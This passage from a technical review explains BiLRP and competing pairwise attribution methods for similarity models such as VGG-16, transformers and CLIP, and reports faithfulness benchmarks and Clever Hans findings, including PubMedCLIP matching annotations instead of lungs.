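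With γ = 1, the shares are (4/3, −1/3), and the pair scores are about 1.78, −0.44, −0.44 and 0.11. Both sets of pair scores add up to 1, but this one involves much less cancellation. Cancellation matters more for pairs than for single features, because multiplying two sets of shares makes oversized shares even larger. When the second activation was 1.9, LRP-0 split a relevance of 1 into 20 and −19. If that happens in both inputs, the pair scores are 400, −380, −380 and 361.

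A similar rule covers pooling layers. In max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, all of a pair's relevance goes to the pair of largest activations, one from each input.

### Why factoring makes BiLRP affordable

Applying the pair rule directly would require storing a number for every pair of neurons in every layer. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 neurons per pixel, or about a million for a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels. Two such photographs would have about 1.1 trillion pairs of neurons in that layer alone.

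The rule has a structure that avoids this. One bracket depends only on the first input and the other only on the second, and the starting relevances are products too. Eberle and colleagues prove that, in every layer, the relevance of a pair is a sum of products:

Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₘ Rⱼₘ Rⱼ′ₘ

Rⱼₘ is the relevance that ordinary LRP gives to neuron j when it explains entry m of the embedding. The pairs therefore don't have to appear until the end:

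1. Run both inputs through the encoder.
2. For each entry of the embedding, run LRP once on the first input and once on the second.
3. For each entry, multiply every relevance from the first input by every relevance from the second, which gives a matrix called the outer product. Add up the matrices.

In the linear example, LRP splits the first entry of the embedding into (1, 2) for x and (2, 1) for x′. Their outer product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 2). The second entry splits into (0, 2) and (0, 1), whose outer product has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). Adding the two matrices gives rows (2, 1) and (4, 4), as before.

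An embedding with h entries requires 2h LRP passes, and each layer requires 2h numbers per neuron instead of one for every pair of neurons. The saving is large only if h is small. Eberle and colleagues took their VGG-16 embedding from the 512 feature maps of the last layer before the classifier. For a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, each map has 4 by 4 positions, so the embedding has 8,192 entries and a pair of photographs requires 16,384 passes.

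Eberle and colleagues cut this to 200 by adding a random projection, a layer that multiplies the embedding by a matrix of random numbers to produce 100 entries. The first layer then needs about 210 million numbers instead of 1.1 trillion. They found the explanations detailed enough at this size. Random projections only roughly preserve dot products, so BiLRP then explains an approximation of the original score. With a standard Gaussian projection to 100 entries, the typical error is 10–14% of the product of the two embeddings' lengths.

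Pooling reduces the computation further by summing each LRP heatmap over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels before taking outer products. This leaves 256 numbers per heatmap and gives the block scores directly, without computing the pixel pairs. Pooling does not change the total score because it only adds scores together. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) pools its LRP results over regions of 15 by 15 pixels.

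Other single-input methods could replace LRP in this recipe, but the result would no longer be a deep Taylor decomposition. Using gradient × input, for example, gives Hessian × Product.

### Three propositions and their assumptions

Eberle and colleagues prove or argue for three properties of BiLRP.

The first proposition, conservation, is that the pair scores in a ReLU network with zero biases add up to the similarity. Standard VGG-16 has biases, so its scores add up to the similarity only approximately. Conservation is also a weak guarantee because it constrains only the total, not how it is divided among pairs. The correct matrices for Models A and B both add up to 2, so a method that swapped them would still satisfy conservation. Opitz and colleagues likewise warn that attribution methods can satisfy such guarantees and still be fundamentally limited in their faithfulness.

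According to the second proposition, BiLRP with γ = 0 is identical to Hessian × Product. The proof assumes that an active neuron's activation equals the sum of its contributions, which again requires zero biases. *Insightful analysis of historical sources* used LRP-0 for its BiLRP explanations, so apart from any effect of biases, those explanations are equivalent to the ones from the noisy baseline, Hessian × Product.

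The proof also suggests why a positive γ might help. Each step of the backward pass includes the ratio aₖ/zₖ. With γ = 0, this ratio is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so a tiny change in the input can switch it from one value to the other. With a positive γ, the ratio rises smoothly from 0 as the neuron becomes active. For the neuron whose contributions are 2 and −1.9, setting γ = 1 gives a ratio of 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, so this barely active neuron has little influence. For this reason, Eberle and colleagues say BiLRP builds a "robustified Hessian".

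The third proposition supports the propagation rule's assumption that cₖₖ′ is roughly constant near the given input. At the embeddings, this factor is exactly 1 for matching entries and 0 for the rest. For lower layers, Eberle and colleagues rely on the same argument about nested sums as deep Taylor decomposition. That argument doesn't bound the error, which could build up over many layers.

With γ = 0 and no biases, the factor is an entry of the Hessian and is constant around almost every input. Treating it as constant is an approximation only when γ is positive, but BiLRP does better in tests with positive γ, so the derivation is less secure for the version that works better. The derivation also leaves the choice of root open, as deep Taylor decomposition does for single inputs, so theory alone cannot justify any particular γ.

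### Too little or too much γ

Eberle and colleagues found that on photographs, a low γ gave noisy explanations with many negative scores. A high γ gave mostly positive scores but was less selective about which parts of the images matched.

The factored form probably explains the loss of selectivity. The LRP heatmaps of one input do not depend on the other input, so the sum of outer products contains information about pairing only because different entries of the embedding have different heatmaps. As γ grows, the rule approaches z⁺, under which heatmaps for different outputs converge on the same pattern. If they differed only in strength, the sum would reduce to the outer product of two heatmaps, one from each image. It would pair every highlighted region of one image with every highlighted region of the other, and would contain no more information than the two separate heatmaps.

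For VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues compromised by setting γ to 0.5 in layers 2–10, 0.25 in layers 11–17, 0.1 in layers 18–24 and 0 in the remaining layers up to the embedding.

### The digit-matching test

Nobody knows the correct pair scores for a photograph, so Eberle and colleagues built a problem with a known answer. A short hand-written program takes two random sequences of six digits and counts the matches between them. The correct explanation is a 6 by 6 matrix that marks the matching digits.

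They then trained a neural network to copy the program. The network represented each digit by ten non-negative numbers, so a sequence became 60 numbers. They made the codes for different digits correlated so that the task would not be too easy. The encoder had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an embedding of 50 entries. After 10,000 training steps, its mean squared error was about 0.001, so it copied the program almost perfectly.

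Eberle and colleagues compared four ways of explaining the copy's scores. They pooled each explanation to 6 by 6 and measured its agreement with the correct matrix by average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices have the same pattern, whatever their scale. In the table, H is the Hessian.

| Method | Score for a pair of features | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (xᵢx′ᵢ′)² | 0.31 |
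| Curvature | (Hᵢᵢ′)² | 0.30 |
| Hessian × Product | xᵢx′ᵢ′Hᵢᵢ′ | 0.77 |
| BiLRP with γ = 0.09 | Propagation rule | 0.89 |

The first two methods were close to useless. For comparison, a matrix with the same number in every cell would have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, since about 3.6 of the 36 cells are matches on average if every pair of equal digits counts as a match. Saliency fails because its formula doesn't involve the network. Hessian × Product found most of the matches but added negative scores. The program never subtracts, so these scores must be errors if the copy works like the program. BiLRP removed most of the negative scores. The best γ was small but not zero.

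This test is good at exposing bad methods, because there is little reason to trust a method on mammograms if it cannot find matching digits in a network that only matches digits. The test also shows that a positive γ can make explanations more accurate and not just better looking, which the photographs could not show.

It is weaker evidence that BiLRP's scores are right elsewhere. The network is small and shallow, and noise and the merging of heatmaps both tend to get worse with depth. Eberle and colleagues could also compare the scores from different values of γ with the right answer, which nobody can do for a real model.

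The claim that a perfect copy must have the same explanation as the original is also questionable. As the section on relevance propagation described, LRP can give different explanations to networks that compute the same function, so another training run could produce an equally good copy with a different BiLRP score. The copy also matches the program only on the codes for actual digits. Hessian × Product uses slopes, which depend on how the network behaves between those codes, where the program defines no answer. Some of the gap between 0.89 and 1 may therefore come from this particular network rather than from an error in BiLRP.

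### Adapting BiLRP to transformers

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) extended BiLRP to models that compare two sentences. Transformers break the assumption of positive homogeneity. For example, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling the activations leaves the result unchanged. Under gradient × input, the contributions to such a layer's output sum to about zero, however large the output is.

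Vasileiou and Eberle fix this by changing only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. They treat the denominator in layer normalisation as a constant, and do the same with the attention weights, as in CP-LRP. For GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, they pass relevance back in proportion to the activations. All other layers use LRP-0, so this version has no γ to tune, and its advantage over Hessian × Product comes from how it treats layer normalisation, attention and GELU. The digit test doesn't show whether this treatment works, because the advantage there came from γ.

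The film-review tests by You and colleagues indirectly support this treatment of attention, but CP-LRP's advantage over AttnLRP depended on the length of the review. On short reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25, so even the better method agreed only modestly with leave-one-out.

BiLRP requires a manageable amount of computation for sentences. With 768-entry embeddings, each pair needs 1,536 backward passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes on a GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory. They point out that the results for a sentence can be reused in other pairs. Comparing 100 sentences with each other, which makes 4,950 pairs, then takes 76,800 passes instead of 7.6 million. Memory can be a tighter limit, and Opitz and colleagues note that memory use grows with both embedding size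 and input length. They recommend BiLRP when a search system needs one compact embedding per text and its developers do not want to constrain how the model is trained.

### How faithful are the transformer explanations?

Vasileiou and Eberle's first test resembles the digit test. They trained a version of BERT to count the nouns that two sentences have in common, then checked whether the explanations linked those nouns. The average cosine similarity with the expected links was 0.81 for BiLRP and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. A simple baseline that directly compares the model's token embeddings reached 0.67. It tended to link any repeated word, noun or not.

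The expected answer is less certain here than in the digit test because the model did not count nouns perfectly. On unseen sentence pairs its mean squared error was 0.87, which corresponds to an error of nearly one noun. An explanation that links the wrong words may therefore reflect a mistake by the model.

The second test used ordinary similarity models. Vasileiou and Eberle ranked the tokens of a sentence by their total pair scores, started from a blank sentence and added the tokens back, most relevant first. At each step they measured how far the embedding was from that of the full sentence. A good ranking should close the distance quickly, giving a small area under the curve. These are the areas for 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard English benchmark:

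| Model | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| mBERT, a multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT, a BERT trained on similarity | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT, based on a GPT-style model | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP did best on all four models, and again on 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, and all the differences were statistically significant. Compared with a random order, BiLRP reduced the area by 24% for BERT but only 7% for SGPT. Hessian × Product was no better than random for BERT and SBERT, so the changes to the backward pass matter.

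Vasileiou and Eberle also checked conservation, meaning whether the relevances add up to the model's output, on 300 samples with SBERT. The totals from Hessian × Product were unrelated to the outputs. BiLRP's totals rose in line with the outputs, and the biases caused the remaining mismatch.

For transformers, the direct evidence that BiLRP pairs the right features is the noun-matching test, because the ranking test and the conservation check don't test the pairing. To rank the tokens, Vasileiou and Eberle summed each token's scores over the whole of the other sentence, which turns the pair matrix back into a heatmap. An explanation that linked every word to the wrong partner could get the same result if each word's total stayed the same. The ranking test also tracks the embedding of one sentence rather than the similarity between two.

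## What other methods score pairs of features, and how well do they track the model?

BiLRP needs a propagation rule for every layer and a dot product at the end, so it works for only some of the models that take two inputs. Other methods only need to run or differentiate the network, and the simplest runs it four times.

### The four-run contrast

Let f(a, b) be the model's score for inputs a and b, and let r be a reference input, such as a black image. The four-run contrast is:

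f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, r) + f(r, r)

The difference f(a, b) − f(r, b) is what a adds to the score when b is present, and f(a, r) − f(r, r) is what a adds when b is absent. The contrast subtracts the second difference from the first, so it measures how much the presence of b changes the effect of a. The pair scores of Models A and B came from this calculation.

Suppose that a equals 1 if the CC image shows a suspicious spot and 0 if it doesn't, and that b is defined the same way for the MLO image. The reference is 0. A model could combine the two with an AND rule, which raises the alarm only if both views show a spot, or an OR rule, which raises it if either does. It could also score each view separately and average the scores.

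| Rule | Spot in both views | Spot in one view | No spot | Shapley value of each view | Four-run contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

For a breast with a spot in both views, all three rules give the same output and the same heatmap. They treat a cancer that appears in only one view very differently.

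Either spot alone would have been enough, so the −1 under OR means that they are redundant, not that they contradict each other or count against cancer.

With more than two features, the contrast for a pair also depends on which of the other features are visible. If an AND rule needs three regions, the contrast for any two of them is 1 when the third is visible and 0 when it is hidden. For an OR rule over three regions, the contrast is 0 when the third is visible and −1 when it is hidden. A pair score is therefore incomplete without a list of which other features were visible.

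The contrast works on any model, including a fusion model. For two views with 81 regions each, scoring every cross-view pair with the other regions visible takes 6,724 runs of a fusion model. A dual encoder needs only 164 encodings, 82 for each view, because it can reuse each encoding in many pairs.

### Integrated Jacobians

Moeller and colleagues divide the contrast for two whole inputs among all pairs of features. They move each input gradually from its reference to its actual value and add up what each pair contributes along the way. This sum is a double integral of the score's mixed second derivatives.

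A dual encoder makes the integral manageable. Its score is Σₖ gₖ(a)·hₖ(b), where g and h are the two encoders and k runs over the entries of the embedding. Because g does not depend on b and h does not depend on a, the double integral splits into a product of two single integrals. The result is:

Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · (Σₖ Jₖᵢ J′ₖⱼ) · (bⱼ − r′ⱼ)

Jₖᵢ is the average slope of embedding entry k with respect to feature i, along a straight line from the reference r to the input a. J′ₖⱼ is the same for the other encoder, with its own reference r′. These tables are the integrated Jacobians that give the method its name. Cross-attention would make g depend on b, so the integral would no longer split.

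The formula has the same structure as BiLRP but uses heatmaps from integrated gradients instead of LRP. If the encoders are ReLU networks without biases and the reference is zero, the gradients don't change along the line from the reference to the input, and the method gives the same scores as Hessian × Product, the noisy baseline. Any advantage over that baseline must come from biases or other kinds of layers, such as those in transformers.

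The method works on any differentiable dual encoder, including one that compares images with text, and needs no retraining. It does require computing the slope of every embedding entry at many points along the line, usually 50. To save computation, Moeller and colleagues score the features of the second-to-last hidden layer instead of the pixels. By that layer, attention has already mixed information between positions, so the score of an image patch may partly reflect other patches.

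The scores add up to the four-run contrast, which equals the similarity only if the three runs with a reference give about zero. Opitz and colleagues describe an exact version whose scores always add up to the similarity, but it requires fine-tuning the model first, so it explains the fine-tuned model, not the original. The formula also gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its reference. If the reference for a mammogram were a black image, black pixels would score zero even if the model relied on them.

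### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients twice. The first application gives every feature a score. That score is itself a function of the input, so a second application can divide it among the features again. Put all the features of both inputs into one list x. The score for features i and j is then:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(r + αβ(x − r))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

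The variables α and β run from 0 to 1, and their product sets the position on the line between reference and input. Each feature also gets a score with itself, which Janizek and colleagues call its main effect. All the scores add up to f(x) − f(r).

The method suits fusion models because it covers main effects, pairs within one view, and pairs across views. It needs only a model with usable second derivatives, not a dot product or separate encoders. If a network just averages two single-view predictions, every cross-view score is zero, as it should be. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* proves this more generally for models that add up separate functions of each feature. It also extends the method to triples of features by applying integrated gradients a third time.

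Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit of scoring pairs with a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is present, and equally low when both or neither are present. Integrated gradients gave both features a score of 0 in both low-output cases. When both features were present, Integrated Hessians gave each a main effect of 5.48 and put −5.48 in each of the two matrix cells for the pair. Both features therefore affect the output, but their interaction cancels their main effects.

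The sizes of these scores aren't interchangeable between methods, although their signs usually agree in simple cases. Take the product x₁·x₂ with both features equal to 1 and a reference of 0. The four-run contrast assigns the whole output of 1 to the pair. Integrated Hessians puts 0.25 in each of the four cells of its matrix, so the pair receives 0.5 and the main effects receive the rest, even though neither feature does anything on its own. For bias-free ReLU dual encoders, its cross-input scores have the same pattern as Hessian × Product but are a quarter of the size.

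Another problem is that ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Dual encoders avoid this because the dot product supplies the curvature between the two inputs. For other ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues compute the explanation after replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape. This requires no retraining, but the scores then describe a slightly different network.

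They found that fewer than 300 points along the line were generally enough, and about 50 often were. On a small network with 500 input features, they estimated that a sampled version of Shapley interactions would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs. Integrated Hessians was far faster. But a mammogram has far more than 500 features, and the number of second derivatives grows with the square of the number of features.

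To check the rankings, they simulated data with ten features and 20 interacting pairs and trained a network that predicted the labels almost perfectly. They then replaced the interactions in the labels with noise, starting with those each method ranked highest, and retrained the network. If a ranking is good, the error should rise quickly. Integrated Hessians beat every heuristic method on all five types of interaction tested, including products and maxima, and did as well as the Shapley methods.

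In a further test on products, the choice of reference clearly affected the results. Averaging over many references drawn from the training data worked best, better than using a single reference with every feature at its minimum, which Janizek and colleagues liken to a black image. This is a reason to be cautious about Integrated Jacobians, which Moeller and colleagues ran with a black image as the reference.

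### Hiding features and fitting pair effects

Shapley and Banzhaf interactions come from game theory and don't use slopes at all. They hide many different subsets of the features, run the model on what remains, and fit a simple formula to the results:

f(M) ≈ e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

M is the set of visible features. The first sum is over the features in M and the second is over pairs of them, so eᵢⱼ is the pair score. With only two features, the formula fits all four possible runs exactly, and e₁₂ is the four-run contrast. With more features, the pair score is a kind of average of the contrast over many contexts.

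Shapley and Banzhaf interactions give different weights to the possible sets of other visible features. In the weighted Banzhaf version, each feature stays visible with probability p, independently of the others. If the model is an AND of three features, the score for any pair is p, because the third feature is visible with probability p. The score could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the p chosen. Integrated Hessians would give the same pair about 0.22. The output comes from all three features together, so each method needs a convention for dividing it among pairs, and no experiment can show that one convention is right.

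*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* introduced FIxLIP, which applies this approach to dual encoders such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. FIxLIP masks parts of the image and parts of the caption separately, encodes each masked version once, and compares every masked image with every masked caption. A thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions would give a million scores from 2,000 encodings. This shortcut cut the time spent running the model by a factor of more than 20 and the total time by a factor of about five. It works because the Banzhaf version masks each part independently, and nobody knows whether Shapley weights can be split in the same way.

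The approach also works for fusion models, since it only needs their outputs. But a network with cross-attention has to process every combination of masked views from scratch, which removes the main saving in computation. There are also many pairs to score. Two views with 81 regions each have 13,041 pairs, counting those within a view, and a larger CLIP model with 196 image patches and a 30-token caption has 25,425. FIxLIP reduces the number to 2,556 by keeping only the 72 features with the largest first-order scores. This could discard the interactions that second-order methods are meant to find. For example, in the network that responds to exactly one of two features, both features have first-order scores of zero when both are present, so FIxLIP would keep neither.

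FIxLIP uses masking in place of a reference. It sets hidden image patches to a flat average colour and stops the model from attending to hidden words. When most of an image is hidden, the input is unlike the model's training data. A higher p keeps more features visible and so avoids the inputs least like that data. In tests on CLIP, p = 0.7 predicted the model's behaviour better when less than half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 did better when more than half was missing.

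### What deletion tests show

Deletion and insertion tests remove or add features in order of their scores and track the output, as in the tests of LRP and BiLRP. Following a 2023 design by Sammani and colleagues, Moeller and colleagues changed either the image or the caption and left the other intact. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. These are the areas under the curves for OpenAI's CLIP:

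| Test | Integrated Jacobians | InteractionCAM | InteractionLIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting image patches (lower is better) | 16.33 | 21.04 | 20.25 | 20.47 |
| Inserting image patches (higher is better) | 24.43 | 20.47 | 20.58 | 20.47 |
| Deleting words (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Inserting words (higher is better) | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

InteractionCAM is a simplified gradient method, and InteractionLIME fits a simple pairwise model to CLIP's behaviour. On images, neither was much better than a random order. On captions, InteractionLIME was competitive, and it beat Integrated Jacobians on a second CLIP model.

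Like BiLRP's ranking test, these tests depend on each patch's total score and hardly on which word the patch was paired with. The comparison also included only second-order methods, so it cannot show that pair scores beat heatmaps.

The FIxLIP experiments deleted features from the image and the caption together, using each method's scores to choose the subset of each size predicted to keep the similarity highest or lowest. Across 1,000 captioned photographs, FIxLIP predicted the effects of deletion better than GAME and Grad-ECLIP, two first-order methods for transformers. It also found features whose removal raised the similarity, which gradient-based methods missed.

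Integrated Jacobians did badly on this test. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* suggests that this is because the method scores only pairs across the two inputs, leaving out main effects and pairs within an input. That is plausible, since the test removes features from both inputs at once. But the test also favours FIxLIP, whose scores are fitted to predict the model's output when features are removed in this way. The 1,000 examples were those with the highest similarity scores, so the result may not hold for poor matches.

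### The pointing game reverses the ranking

Another test directly measures how well an explanation pairs words with objects. It joins four photographs, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, into one image, with a caption that names one to four of the objects. A good explanation should score each word positively with its own object and negatively with the others. The result is the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that meets this standard. A random explanation gets 0.25.

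| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (first-order) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (first-order) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP with Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

First-order methods get steadily worse as the caption names more objects. When it names all four, every part of the image matters, and a heatmap cannot show which word each part belongs to. This is the same problem as with Models A and B, but in a real network. When the caption names only one object, a heatmap of the image explains much of the prediction, and Shapley values were close to Integrated Jacobians.

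Integrated Jacobians did better than FIxLIP when the caption named two or more objects, but worse on the deletion test. It seems the better choice for finding which region of one input matches which region of the other. FIxLIP is better for predicting what the model would do if parts of both inputs were missing. A paper that reports only one of these tests can make either method look better, depending on which one it reports.

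Unlike deletion tests, the pointing game assumes that the model itself matches words to objects correctly. If CLIP confused the cat with the tractor, a faithful explanation would show the confusion and lose points. Another comparison by Moeller and colleagues has the same weakness. It checked whether the highest-scoring patch for a word was inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On COCO, Integrated Jacobians succeeded in 79.0% of cases and InteractionCAM in 54.6%. A gap that large on the same model is hard to explain without a real difference between the methods, but the test doesn't show how many of Integrated Jacobians' failures were due to the model's own errors.

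### Medical captions

In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) applied FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a medical dual encoder trained on images and captions from the scientific literature. BiomedCLIP splits rare words into fragments, so "saddle embolus", a large clot in the artery to the lungs, becomes "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Hiding only some of these fragments produces nonsense, and a radiologist can't interpret a score for "dle". Rymarski and colleagues therefore used a grammar parser to group related words before fitting the pair effects, and hid or showed each group as a whole.

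On captions of fewer than ten words, grouping raised the area between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79. The scores varied by 0.34 and 0.41 around those averages, so the gain is small by comparison. On captions of more than 30 words, the original fragments did slightly better.

Rymarski and colleagues attribute the result on long captions to BiomedCLIP's attention to background noise, which the fragments capture and the groups smooth out. If so, the fragments explained the model more faithfully there, although the groups were easier to read. Their other measure, adjusted R², was higher for the groups on long captions. It measures how well the fitted formula matches the model's outputs, minus a penalty for each extra term, so it favours methods with fewer features. The fragment explanations also used only 50,000 masked inputs for more than 70 features, which may have been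 too few.

The examples are more informative than the averages. The word "arrow" interacted strongly with an arrow drawn on the image. On a breast image, the arrow pointing at a nodule contributed more to the match with "nodule" than the nodule did. Turning an image of a liver upside down reduced the similarity from 0.46 to 0.31 and shifted much of the weight to printed numbers. A heatmap could also reveal reliance on an arrow, but it would not show which word the model matched to the arrow. The study included no first-order method, so it does not show how much scoring pairs added.

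### Recovering rules that researchers planted

The strongest test of whether pair scores track a model's logic uses a rule known in advance. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted such rules in decision models, language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. Each case had a short clinical note about a minor complaint and an instruction to classify the note as an emergency if it contained certain code words. Some instructions required at least one of two or three words (OR), and others required both of two words (AND).

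Delaunay explained only decisions in which the model had followed the rule. First-order Shapley values found the code words well, with a precision of at least 0.96 for both kinds of rule. They couldn't tell the rules apart, because AND and OR give the same credit to each word. Delaunay then computed Shapley interactions among the five highest-ranked words, which takes 32 runs, and checked whether they gave the right pairs the right sign. The table shows how often each method recovered the whole rule, pooled over six models:

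| Rule | Shapley interactions, probabilities | Shapley interactions, log-odds | Pairwise leave-one-out, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, two words | 0.877 | 0.975 | 0.790 |
| OR, three words | 0.825 | 0.963 | 0.200 |
| AND, two words | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.987 |

Pairwise leave-one-out deletes two words from the full note. It fails on the three-word OR because the third word still triggers the rule, so the contrast is close to zero. Shapley interactions also include contexts where the third word is missing. When Delaunay ran the four-run contrast on the correct pair with the rest of the note deleted, the contrast had the right sign in 98–100% of cases.

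The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which enlarges differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Log-odds helped under an OR rule, where most probabilities were above 0.95 and left little room for the pair to stand out. Under an AND rule, log-odds turned probabilities near 0 into very large negative numbers and magnified small errors.

The choice of scale can determine the sign of the contrast. Suppose two findings contribute independently and each adds 3 to the log-odds, which start at −2. The contrast in log-odds is zero. But the probabilities are 0.12 with neither finding, 0.73 with one and 0.98 with both, so their contrast is 0.98 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.12 = −0.36, which looks like OR. If the log-odds start at −4 and each finding adds 2, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and their contrast is +0.28, which looks like AND. A claim that a diagnostic model treats two views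 as redundant therefore needs to specify whether it refers to probabilities or log-odds.

Delaunay's results show that the signs of pair interactions can recover the logic of a working language model. The digit test of BiLRP, which used a small network, showed less. But Delaunay's results cover short texts with one or two strong triggers, and a tumour's appearance in two mammograms is a much weaker and more diffuse signal. The benchmark also checks the sign of each interaction but barely tests its size.

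In a final experiment, Delaunay asked four language models to predict the decisions of one of the smaller models on 55 notes, without showing them the rule. Gemma4-31B was right 80.0% of the time, both with no explanation and with first-order Shapley values in log-odds. Adding the signs of the pairs raised this to 98.2%. Most of the improvement came from ten notes that contained only one of the two words an AND rule required. Gemma4-31B got all ten wrong with the first-order scores and all ten right with the pair signs. Nimble-9B improved from 80.0% to 96.4%, while Gemma4-8B gained less than two percentage points and Tev1-4B became slightly worse.

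## What have joint explanations revealed about trained models?

The tests with planted rules used models whose logic researchers knew in advance. Other studies have computed pair scores for models whose logic nobody knew, and some found surprising matches. Two ordinary heatmaps of the same similarity score, one for each input, would have revealed some of these matches just as well.

Whether pair scores would have added information depends on how many regions mattered. The two heatmaps give the row and column totals of the pair matrix. If no pair score is negative and only one region of the first image is relevant, all the nonzero scores are in that region's row, and the heatmap of the second image already gives each of them. Pair scores add information when several regions matter in both inputs, or when positive and negative scores cancel in the totals.

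### Muzzles, faces and a corner flag

In 2020, Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to explain similarity scores from layer 31 of VGG-16, the last layer before its classifier. As one might hope, BiLRP linked the eyes of two different birds and the front ends of two aeroplanes, but it also linked a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In another pair of photographs, the similarity came from a small white calf in one of them, rather than from the two large animals a viewer would expect to match. In a cluttered pair, the network did not match the two cats, and many pair scores were negative.

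A heatmap would have been enough to find the calf, because the surprise is that the calf mattered. It would probably have been enough for the muzzle too, if little else in the two photographs was relevant. It would not have been enough for the cats, because a heatmap can show that a cat contributed to the score, but not that it contributed by matching something other than the second cat. These examples were all hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how often VGG-16 makes odd matches.

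Eberle and colleagues also compared layers. On photographs of faces, explanations at layer 31 covered only the eyes or nose, while those at layer 17 covered much more. They suspected that the top layer had become too specialised in its original task to tell faces apart. To check, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of five layers, using two face collections (UFI and LFW) and illustrations from early astronomy textbooks. These are the accuracies:

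| Dataset | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFI faces | 605 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| LFW faces | 61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Textbook illustrations | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The fall from 0.62 to 0.19 fits their suspicion, but it could have other causes. For a face of 64 by 64 pixels, layer 31 has only a 2 by 2 grid of positions and an eighth as many activations as layer 17, so it has lost a lot of detail anyway. The explanations also narrowed to a few lines on the textbook illustrations, where accuracy hardly fell. A narrow explanation is therefore a reason to test a layer, but it doesn't predict how badly the layer will do. Coverage is a property of each image separately, so two heatmaps would have raised the same suspicion.

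Eberle and colleagues studied invariance, the ability to recognise a thing after it has moved or turned. They measured it on sports videos by dividing the average similarity of nearby frames by the average similarity of all frames. The ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, but BiLRP showed that in some videos the similarity came only partly from the moving athlete. It linked parts of a diver's rotating body across frames, but for a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizeable part of the similarity score came from the corner flag, which had not moved. For a golfer, some of the score came from a small red object in the grass.

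The ratio therefore overstated how well the network coped with movement. Heatmaps of the two football frames would have revealed the flag. The more favorable result for the diver requires pair scores, because heatmaps could show that the body mattered but not whether the network tracked each part as it turned.

### Right answers for irrelevant reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. Researchers use the name for models that give right answers for irrelevant reasons, and the corner flag is a mild case. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for more serious cases in foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

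Their medical example is PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images and captions. They built a COVID-19 detector on top of it, using chest X-rays from two sources: a large hospital collection from before the pandemic, with no COVID cases, and a GitHub collection with both COVID and COVID-free images. According to the 2024 preprint, the detector reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every hospital image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-free GitHub images as COVID.

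Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to explain why PubMedCLIP rated two COVID-positive X-rays as similar. The pair scores linked text-like annotations on the two images, not the lungs. The images did belong together, since both patients had COVID, but the annotations had nothing to do with the disease.

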